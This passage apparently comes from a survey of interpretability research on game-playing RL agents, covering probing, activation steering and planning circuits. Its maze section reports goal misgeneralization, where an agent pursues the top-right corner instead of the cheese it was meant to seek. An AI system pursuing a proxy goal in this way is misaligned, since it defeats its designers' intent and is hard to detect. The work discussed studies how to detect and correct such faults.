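The team also looked for concepts that nobody had defined in advance. As Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they took the continuation of a game that AlphaZero's search preferred and one it rated lower, and looked for a direction v that satisfied

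v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and the lower-rated continuation. Of all the directions that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest weights in total. If AlphaZero preferred a continuation because it contained more of something, such as active pieces, v might represent that something. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

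To focus on advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. Many of the resulting directions were still likely to be familiar or to fit only a single position, so they filtered the directions in two ways.

They checked whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students improved much more from training on these positions than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

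They also checked for novelty by testing whether v was easier to construct from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The test is indirect because it depends on how AlphaZero's network represents the human games, not on what human players know.

Four grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations but no description of the concept, and finally tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

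| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king's position enough for White to sacrifice the queen later, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the training and two after it.

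The results are encouraging, but Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept because it had so few participants. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the spread of gains and losses across the 13 concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement would be less certain but still statistically significant. A bigger problem is that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange, computer-like moves in general. Schut and colleagues could rule out a general effect in the student network by comparing its results with those from training on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

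Still, the study addresses the complaint that probing can find only concepts people have already programmed, but the new concepts come without an explanation. Schut and colleagues describe the bishop example roughly as exploiting weaknesses and improving piece placement, and warn that this description may be incomplete. A grandmaster can apparently learn to apply such a concept before anyone can say exactly what it is.

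### Chess960: the same concepts in unfamiliar positions

Ordinary chess games all start from the same position, so certain arrangements of pieces come up often. A probe for "control of the centre" might be detecting a few of these common arrangements instead of the concept itself. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested this with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces. This makes memorised openings useless but leaves the rules and strategic principles mostly the same.

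Lomasov and colleagues studied a different network from AlphaZero, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level without search but plays Chess960 much less well. Strong players picked out 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The ordinary chess positions came from an existing collection of puzzles. They trained three kinds of probe on ordinary positions and tested them on both ordinary and Chess960 positions.

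| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

These figures are for the most accurate kind of probe, and guessing would score 50%. Lomasov and colleagues report an overall drop of 10–20%, but in their detailed results accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the six concepts and three kinds of probe, with an average of 7.6.

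They concluded that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract concepts. That may be partly true, given how badly the network plays Chess960. But a probe can also fail because it learned patterns specific to ordinary chess, even if the network represents the concept well in both games. New probes trained only on Chess960 might have shown which explanation was right. They did no better, but they had only 40 examples of each concept to learn from, so their poor accuracy is hard to interpret. Most of the original probes also stayed well above chance in Chess960 positions, which suggests that much of what they detected carries over.

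Lomasov and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from about 80–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They describe the later layers as "alien", but McGrath and colleagues, who saw a similar decline for some concepts in AlphaZero, suggested that a network may stop keeping a concept in simple form once it has used it. Lomasov and colleagues give no results for the raw board or an untrained network, so the high accuracy in the early layers might come mostly from the board itself, which those layers have hardly processed.

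### Capture the Flag: one game on many maps

In Capture the Flag, two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it back to their own base. The agent plays every match on a newly generated map, whereas a chess program always plays on the same board. The agent sees the game in the first person, as a human player would, and learns from the points it scores and whether its team wins.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) tested whether the answers to 200 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?", could be read from the agent's activations. The game engine supplied the correct answers. They used linear probes of the same basic type as McGrath and colleagues, and measured each probe by the chance that it would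 score a moment when the answer was yes higher than a moment when it was no. Guessing would give 50%.

The probe scored 91% at detecting whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases. The same probe scored 70% on a simpler agent trained by self-play. Both agents received the same kind of images, so the first agent had learned to make this fact easier to read. But this comparison does not show how much a probe could have read from the images alone. The screen displays some information about the flags, which may have made a few of the 200 facts easy to read.

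Jaderberg and colleagues repeated the test throughout training. The agent's activations first represented facts about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Later they also represented facts about teammates and about tagging opponents, which sends them back to their base. Training did not reward the agent for representing any of these facts.

After about 45,000 games of training, a probe had to combine many neurons to detect whether the agent's teammate was holding the flag. By around 200,000 games, a single neuron was active when the teammate had the flag and inactive otherwise. More training had therefore made the agent easier to interpret in this respect, because a researcher could now find the concept by checking neurons one at a time.

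Since the maps kept changing, the neuron couldn't have been responding just to a particular place. But Jaderberg and colleagues picked out this neuron and a few others because each matched a known fact so well, and the rest may be much harder to understand. The match also doesn't show that the agent relied on the neuron. One way to test this would be to switch the neuron off while a teammate carried the flag and see whether the agent still escorted the teammate.

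They also made a t-SNE plot of the agent's activations, as Reed and colleagues later did for Gato. The points clustered by the combination of circumstances in the game, such as who held each flag and what kind of room the agent was in. Differences in the raw inputs are less likely to explain these clusters than Gato's, because all the points came from one game, although different kinds of rooms do look different on screen.

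### XLand: a goal that changes from task to task

Researchers can use XLand to test whether any of this extends to a generalist agent. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained an XLand agent that predates the one the Adaptive Agents Team described in 2023. It moves around three-dimensional worlds, carries objects and deals with other players. The goal it receives might be to hold a purple sphere near a yellow one, or to be near the yellow sphere while an opponent is in sight. Each alternative is called an option, and the agent earns reward for every moment that at least one option is fulfilled.

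Stooke and colleagues used Kohonen maps, which are named after their inventor and work differently from linear probes. A Kohonen map is a set of points arranged in a flat disc, each with its own list of numbers, as long as the list of activations. The method goes as follows:

1. Take the agent's activations at one moment and find the point on the map whose numbers are closest to them.
2. Move that point's numbers a little closer to the activations.
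3. Do the same for neighbouring points on the disc, but by smaller amounts the further away they are.
4. Repeat for many other moments.

Each point on the finished map stands for a group of similar moments, and neighbouring points stand for similar groups. The map is built without labels. Stooke and colleagues then checked how often a property, such as "the agent is holding an object", was true of the moments at each point. They used the points to guess whether the property was true at a given moment.

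Stooke and colleagues scored these guesses by balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often the guess is right when the property is true and how often it is right when the property is false. Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when a property is rare. If the agent holds an object 5% of the time, always guessing "no" is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5. They counted a property as represented if the balanced accuracy was at least 0.8.

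Researchers collected 30,000 episodes on tasks that the agent had not seen in training, and made separate maps of the activations in three parts of the network: the memory, the part that processes the goal, and the part that combines the two before the agent chooses an action. The memory represented whether the agent was holding an object and whether the episode had just begun. The goal-processing part represented how many options the goal had, but this information did not carry over to the part that combines the two.

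The network also represented whether the agent was currently earning reward. Reward shaped the network's parameters during training but was never part of its input, so the agent has to work this out by comparing what it sees with the goal it has been given. This concept is more abstract than "my teammate has the flag", because the same scene can be rewarding under one goal and not under another. The agent also has a built-in component that predicts which relations between objects currently hold, which may have helped produce this representation, so it did not necessarily arise from reward alone.

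By contrast, Stooke and colleagues did not find the state of every relation mentioned in the goal in the agent's activations. The missing relations included some that mattered only for options the agent wasn't pursuing. They suggested that the agent mainly tracks what matters for its current plan, which would be efficient. If the concepts in a generalist agent's activations depend on its current goal, researchers would have to probe it under many goals to find them all.

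The evidence for this is weak, however, because a Kohonen map groups moments by their overall similarity and can easily miss a concept that affects only a few activations. A linear probe trained to find the unpursued options might still detect them. The positive results are fairly impressive, because the map revealed the property without being fitted to it.

Stooke and colleagues also tested the agent on 500 tasks with simple goals by changing its goal in the middle of an episode, which had never happened in training. After the change, the agent did almost as well as when they erased its memory and let it start afresh with the new goal. This shows that the agent follows its current goal rather than an old plan. But they changed the agent's input, not its activations, so the test does not show whether the agent uses its representation of being in a rewarding state.

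### The three agents compared

| | AlphaZero | Capture the Flag agent | XLand agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Chess | One game on changing maps | Many games, with the goal as input |
| What researchers looked for | Stockfish's formulas and 116 other concepts | 200 facts about the game | A short list of properties |
| Source of the labels | Chess engine and custom code | Game engine | Simulator |
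| Main method | Linear probes | Linear probes and single neurons | Kohonen maps |
| Main comparisons | Raw board, random network, random numbers | A simpler agent, earlier stages of training | Balanced accuracy of at least 0.8 |
| Evidence that the agent uses the concepts | Strengthening some concepts improved its choice of moves | Correlation only | Correlation only |

Recognisable concepts turned up in all three agents, so performing many tasks does not by itself make an agent's activations unreadable. Because all three learned mainly from reward, differences in training complicate this comparison less than they would one with robot VLAs. (Researchers have since probed VLAs as well, often as a first step towards changing their behaviour.)

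The scores cannot be used to judge which agent is easier to read, because an r² of 0.75, a 91% chance of ranking two moments correctly and a balanced accuracy of 0.8 measure different things, and the concepts differ in difficulty. The single neuron in the Capture the Flag agent also has no equivalent in what Stooke and colleagues found. They identified single points on their maps that matched properties such as being in a rewarding state, but each point summarises a pattern across many neurons.

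The probing evidence is stronger for AlphaZero than for the XLand agent mostly because researchers have examined AlphaZero more thoroughly. They probed it layer by layer and throughout its training, used better controls, and tested whether some of the concepts affect its moves. Labels are available for the same work on the XLand agent, because the simulator tracks every object and relation that a goal can mention. Researchers could train linear probes for these relations under some goals and test them under others, with an untrained copy of the network for comparison. This would show whether a generalist agent represents a purple sphere the same way when the sphere is part of its goal and when it is irrelevant.

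## Steering a maze-solving agent by changing its activations

Mini and colleagues changed the activations of a network that controls a mouse in a maze, then watched where the mouse went to find out which activations guide it. The network has 3.5 million parameters, too many for anyone to understand by inspection, but its behaviour is easy to follow on a map of the maze. They also chose it because it was a known case of goal misgeneralization.

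### Cheese or corner

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. It could still find its way through mazes it had never seen, so only its goal had failed to carry over. Training could not correct this because going to the corner and going to the cheese had always earned the same reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the idea for such a task to a 2019 proposal by Hubinger.

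Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by two conditions. The agent earns little of the intended reward in the new situation, and its path τ satisfies

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here p_agt is the probability of the path averaged over agents that pursue various goals, and p_dev is its probability averaged over policies that pursue none. Both could be calculated in a small grid world. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for the path of a policy that got stuck. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, where researchers usually have to judge from an agent's behaviour whether it is pursuing a goal.

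More varied training reduces the problem. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, normally at the far right of the level. Agents trained on such levels usually ran to the end even when the coin was elsewhere. Agents did this much less if the coin had been placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. For the maze, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, each with the cheese placed in a different-sized region around the corner. The agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the agent from this series trained with a 5 by 5 region.

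A test in CoinRun also showed that the critic's value estimates can be a poor guide to the actor's goal. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, but the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there.

### Predicting which way the mouse will go

In many mazes the 5 by 5 agent goes to the cheese instead of the corner, and in some it goes to neither and settles in a dead end. To see whether they could predict the choice from the maze's layout, Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork.

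The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes it had not been fitted to. It used the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the fork, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when each of these was small.

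The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. In Mini and colleagues' examples, the mouse made a detour of four squares for cheese near the corner but would not make one of two squares when the cheese was further from the corner. This suggests that the agent had learned something between "get the cheese" and "go to the corner".

They also concluded, on thin evidence, that cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close, whatever the length of the route. This would be surprising, because only the number of steps would matter to an agent that simply maximised its discounted reward. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese lowered the regression's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. When Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 agents from the series, this distance had no effect in three of them and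 the opposite effect in a fourth.

The regression meets the standard of beating a simple baseline on new mazes. But fitting it required thousands of runs with the cheese outside its usual region, so Mini and colleagues could not have used it to predict the fault before moving the cheese.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and looked at how each channel responded. In channel 55, the activations were positive around the cheese and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moved with the cheese. They found eleven such channels by eye.

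They then patched in activations for these eleven channels from other mazes, with the cheese either in the same place or elsewhere.

| Channels replaced | What they measured | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different or random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | How often the preferred move at the fork changed (200 mazes) | 11% | 40% |
| The eleven cheese channels | Average change in action probabilities (30 mazes) | 0.88% | 1.26% |
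| Eleven other channels | Average change in action probabilities (30 mazes) | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The results at the fork are good evidence that the channels carry the cheese's position and that the network uses it. The averages are less impressive, though small numbers are to be expected because they cover every square of the maze, including corridors with only one sensible way to go. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, patching them from a maze with the cheese in the same place should have changed almost nothing, but it changed more than patching the other eleven did. Mini and colleagues suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. They also accept that the channels probably carry some other information.

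### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

If channel 55 marks the position of the cheese, a false mark should attract the mouse. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, at the grid point corresponding to a chosen square. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese, although they had changed only one of 32,768 activations. Replacing all the channel's negative activations with a constant made little further difference, so only the positive patch seems to matter.

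To measure success, they removed the cheese and calculated a score for every square in the maze:

P = (π(a₁) × π(a₂) × … × π(aₜ))^(1/t)

The terms inside the brackets are the probabilities that the agent takes each correct step on the shortest route to the square, and t is the number of steps. If a route has three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their product is 0.432 and the score is its cube root, about 0.76. Taking the root makes routes of different lengths comparable.

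In medium-sized mazes, changing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and changing all eleven channels gave 0.695. These scores are not success rates. With a score of 0.65 on a 20-step route, the mouse would follow the route without a wrong or wasted step about once in 5,500 attempts, although it might still arrive after some detours.

Control depended heavily on where the target was. The score was about 0.9 for squares on the route from the start to the top right corner, but the mouse would often have passed through those squares without the change. The score fell below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off that route, though it was still higher than the unmodified agent's at every distance. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the changes to the activations, so the network must also detect cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues did not find.

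### The cheese vector

A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from a network's activations to change its behaviour. Mini and colleagues made one by comparing two images of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, with the mouse at its starting square in both:

v = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese)

Here h is the full list of activations at the layer with the eleven channels. They then ran the agent through the maze and replaced the activations at every step with

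h′ = h + αv

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to 1 adds it.

Suppose the layer had only three activations. At the start they are (4, 1, 2) with cheese and (1, 1, 3) without it, so the cheese vector is the difference, (3, 0, −1). Subtracting this vector at the start gives the same result as erasing the cheese from the image. Later, at another square, the activations are (5, 2, 1). Subtracting the vector gives (2, 2, 2), but erasing the cheese there might have given (1, 2, 3). Subtracting the vector is only an approximation everywhere except the start, because the activations also depend on where the mouse is, and it was not obvious that the method would work.

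Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the fork. Mini and colleagues also tried adding random numbers of similar size, which made the mouse's movements partly incoherent but didn't make it ignore the cheese. The effect therefore depends on the particular vector and not just on disturbing the network.

Adding the cheese vector, however, had almost no effect. If the vector controlled how strongly cheese attracts the mouse, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that the vector instead affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting the vector would then stop the network from detecting the cheese, while adding it would change little, because the network already detects it.

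Two other results support this explanation. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze, but usually failed if it was further away. A vector for a general attraction to cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was. In some mazes, the mouse with the vector applied behaved exactly as it did when the researchers removed the cheese from the image. In a few others it did not, so hiding the cheese cannot be the vector's whole effect.

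Mini and colleagues described the eleven channels as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of their original write-up objected that the channels might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. The researchers replied that any motivation must consist of simpler computations like this one, and that changing where the agent locates the cheese is one way of redirecting it. The maze makes this hard to settle because the only thing the agent can do with cheese is go to it. A game where the agent sometimes had to avoid cheese could test whether the same channels still tracked it. But the evidence from the maze fits a change in what the network detects better than a change in what it seeks, and removing a bad goal from an AI system would require the latter.

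### The top-right vector

Alex Turner, who supervised the project, made another vector to attract the mouse to the top-right corner. In many mazes, walls block the extreme top right of the grid. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more drawn to the top right when it could get closer to that point. Turner therefore opened a corridor to the corner in one maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. In both versions, the mouse was at the start and the cheese was in the same place.

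Adding the top-right vector often sent the mouse to the top-right corner in mazes where it had previously settled in a dead end. In one maze, the vector had a small effect at half strength and a strong one at full strength. Multiplying it by five added little, and multiplying it by 20 made the mouse's moves incoherent. In some small mazes the vector did nothing. When Turner added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, so the two changes did not interfere with each other.

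Top-right vectors transferred between mazes better than cheese vectors did. One vector worked well in a second maze, but in a third it seemed to make the mouse go up and then right, without quite reaching the corner. Vectors from small mazes could send the mouse to the middle of larger ones. This may be because the vector marks a position on the grid, and the corner of a small maze is closer to the middle of the image.

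Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why. Grietzer's idea about the cheese vector might also apply here. An ordinary maze has no corridor to the extreme corner, so subtracting the network's signal for one would remove something that was never there. Nobody has tested this, but each vector worked only when adding or subtracting it contradicted what was in the image.

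Turner also tried the cheese vector on other agents in the series. He had predicted, with 80% confidence, that it would work on at least seven of the 14. It worked on essentially all those that went out of their way for cheese, although less cleanly on some. The method therefore works on more than one network, but all these agents have the same design and play the same game.

### Why the choice of comparison matters

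Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, found that steering vectors made by comparing activations can fail even in a very simple environment. Their agent could reach its goal by an upper or a lower route, and they wanted to make it prefer one. They averaged the activations from successful trips along each route, subtracted one average from the other, and added the result to the agent's activations. This had little effect on the agent's choice of route. It took the upper route 41% of the time with steering and 43% without it.

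This is because the agent had no memory, so its activations depended only on its current observation. At the fork, it observed the same thing whichever way it was about to go, so the difference between the activations was exactly zero. The averages differed only because of what the agent observed after it had chosen. The cheese vector avoids this problem because it comes from two different images.

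Poupart and colleagues solved it by using the network's gradients, which show how small changes in the activations would alter the probability of each action:

v = average of (G − b) ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

G is the reward that followed an action under a new, temporary objective, b is the reward typically expected, and ∇ₕ log π(a | o) is the direction of change in the activations h that most increases the probability of action a, given observation o. When an action led to more reward than usual, the vector therefore shifts in the direction that makes that action more likely.

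For example, suppose there are two activations and the log-odds of going up equal 2h₁ − h₂. If the probability of going up is 0.43, the gradient of its logarithm is (1 − 0.43) × (2, −1), or (1.14, −0.57). Adding half of this gradient to the activations raises the log-odds by 1.425, which increases the probability to about 0.76. In the two-route environment, vectors made this way raised the use of the upper route to 82%, compared with 86% after retraining the network.

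Poupart and colleagues also used the method on Maia, a chess network trained to predict human moves. They made separate vectors for three tactics (forks, pins and skewers) from 40 puzzles each. On new puzzles, the vector for the right tactic multiplied the probability of the correct move by about 1.5 on average, and all three vectors together multiplied it by about 2.2. The combination may have worked better because the tactics have something in common that each vector strengthened. But they did not scale the combined vectors down, so part of the gain may have come from changing the activations by a larger amount.

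### What nobody has explained about the maze agent

These experiments show that certain activations affect the mouse's route, but not how the network computes a route. Mini and colleagues said they did not deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of the eleven channels. Channels 55 and 42 both follow the cheese, for instance, but a false mark in channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

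*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer and finds many channels that seem to represent directions such as "go up" and "go right". When the cheese is in the region where it appeared during training, these channels indicate the route to it, but when the cheese is elsewhere, they often indicate the top right corner instead. The fault is therefore visible in this layer, but it may begin earlier. *Exploring shard-like behavior* finds that the influence of nearby cheese is strongest in the later layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) studies another maze-solving network and identifies features for walls and paths, along with a tendency to move to the top right even when there is no goal.

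One proposal is that many components each make a particular move more likely, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the last layers add up these effects. This would fit the mouse's mixed behaviour. But no one has replaced the network, or even a large part of it, with a hand-built version that makes the same choices, so there is no tested account of its algorithm.

### What happens when there are several targets

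The cheese channels were easy to find partly because the agent had only one target. A later study examined an agent trained on Heist, a maze game with four targets. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. Its network had five convolutional layers, compared with the cheese-seeking agent's 15.

The researchers placed each target in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the activations as the agent approached. In the middle layers, the same channels responded to all four targets, and the target mainly affected how strongly they responded. Each channel's average activation rose and fell in almost the same way for every target, with correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96. If the network had worked like the maze agent's, different channels should have responded to different targets. Some channels in the first layer did specialise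 in one kind of target, but this specialisation had largely disappeared by the middle layers.

The network seemed to select targets by spatial gating, marking regions of the maze instead of particular objects. Strongly negative activations covered the areas the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero as it collected each target. When the researchers set the activations for three arms of a four-armed maze to zero, the agent always went to the fourth arm and avoided the other three, whichever targets they contained.

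Adding the same number to every activation in one layer, a very crude intervention, also changed which key the agent went to first. In a maze without locks, it went to the blue key first 93% of the time without the intervention, and to the green key first 94% of the time when 4.8 was added. Raising all the activations makes them resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is already gone. This explanation does not account for the effect of subtracting 5.8, which sent the agent to the red key 52% of the time. Steering towards or away from a particular target, as Mini and colleagues had done, was much less effective.

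The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Individual features still responded to several targets, as the channels had. So looking for one channel or feature per goal, which worked for cheese, can fail with only four goals, even in a small agent that plays a single game.

Heist's goals always come in the same order, so the network only has to represent how far the game has progressed, and it can do that with a single scale from strongly negative to zero. A generalist agent that receives its goals in any order could not rely on such a scale, so not every agent with several goals can work this way. The two agents also differed in size and training, and most of the Heist results come from one saved version of the network.

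Agents trained on more than one goal can still behave predictably. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to seek one coloured shape, or first one and then another. They then gave the agents a choice between two objects, usually ones the agents had never trained on. Using a single score per object for each agent, they could predict which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents trained on two goals often kept some attraction to the colour or shape of the first. Brown and Young could also predict much of this from the training history with a simple model of how preferences change, without looking inside the networks.

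Steering was less successful in Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft that rewards many achievements, from gathering wood to fighting monsters. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes linear probes that predicted which achievement or item the agent would get next. The probes were no more accurate than probes on the raw observations, though both were accurate, and using them as steering vectors did not change the agent's goals. The experimenter did change the goals by retraining copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and transferring the parameters that changed most to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million parameters was enough for the original to do as well on the new task as the retrained copy. This method still required retraining, whereas Mini and colleagues could redirect the mouse without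 any.

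## Recovering planning algorithms from Sokoban and chess agents

Mini and colleagues could redirect the maze agent without knowing how it computes a route. To explain that, they would need its algorithm, the series of steps from what the network observes to what it does. Probes and steering vectors are reliable only in conditions like those they were tested in, whereas an algorithm should also hold for untested inputs. Researchers can also use the algorithm to predict what will happen when they remove or strengthen one part of the network, then make that change to check the prediction.

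Researchers have made the most progress in recovering planning algorithms from agents that play Sokoban and chess. Both games reward planning, but an agent could play them well either by working out the consequences of its moves or by applying many rules of thumb. The two kinds of agent might choose the same moves in familiar positions but very different ones in unfamiliar positions, so it matters which kind training has produced.

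### Three steps to show that a Sokoban agent plans

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no built-in component for predicting how the board will change. If it plans, it must have learned to do so from reward alone.

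The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design from 2019. It has three layers with a memory, and each layer has 32 channels laid out on the same 8-by-8 grid as the board. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

Bush and colleagues counted the agent as planning if it formed possible sequences of actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted. They tested for this in three steps.

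The researchers first trained probes to predict what the agent would do on each square. One probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, and the other predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe chose among up, down, left, right and never, and the correct answers came from the agent's later moves. Each probe used only the 32 activations at its square, and did far better than a probe trained on the raw board. Adding the activations from the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

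They then watched the plans develop by drawing the probes' predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that looks for a route from both ends until the two halves meet. In some levels, the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked.

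Those examples could be unusual, but Bush and colleagues also measured how much the plans improved across 1,000 episodes. They made the agent wait for five steps at the start of each episode, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of what the agent would eventually do became more accurate during the wait, even though nothing on the board changed.

Finally, they altered the plans. To make the network represent a particular answer at a square, they added the probe's weights for that answer, w, to the activations there, g:

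g′ = g + w

This raises the probe's score for that answer from w · g to w · g + ‖w‖². Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

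| What took the long route | Vectors used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because a large disturbance along the short route sometimes makes the agent avoid it. But the trained vectors did much better in every case. They marked only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. When Bush and colleagues ran the probes on the altered network, the arrows traced the whole long route in some examples.

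The timing in training also suggests that the agent plans, since it began to benefit reliably from extra time to think only once the probes could decode its plans well. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

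### Reading the algorithm from the weights

The probes showed that plans grow from both ends but not how the network makes them grow. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of this process for another DRC agent, trained on 10-by-10 boards. They looked at all 96 channels in its three layers and found they could read the plan without probes. In 59 of the channels, which they call path channels, a high activation at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Some channels combine several directions.

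Because each path channel has a simple meaning, the weights connecting the channels also make sense. They come in small filters called kernels, which compute a square's new activation from its neighbours. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor, the target is on square 7, and the box has to be pushed right six times. The algorithm works roughly like this:

1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets activate the "push right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 6, next to the target.
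2. Another kernel copies the activation one square forward, to square 2 and then 3. Its mirror image copies the activation backward from square 6 to 5 and then 4. The path is now complete.
3. Other kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, so the path can turn. These are weaker, so the path tends to go straight for as long as it can.
4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same copying kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for another route.
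5. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The network also has separate channels for the near and the distant future. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, it can store the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is finished.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by clearing the path channels' memory at each step, which cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. To test the suppression between directions, they built a level with two equally good routes and removed the kernels connecting "push down" and "push right". Both routes then stayed active, as the account predicts.

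They also compared editing the channels with editing the activations using probes, measuring how often each made the agent take a different action. For box movements, the channels worked in 86.3% of cases and the probes in 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain the probes' lower scores by saying that probes also give weight to channels that merely accompany the plan, and so predict behaviour without causing it.

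On a 40-by-40 board, paths have to be much longer than any the agent trained on, and its activations fade before the two ends of a path meet. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the copying kernels by 1.4, and the agent solved one such level. One level is little evidence of general ability, but it would have been hard to think of this change without knowing what the kernels do.

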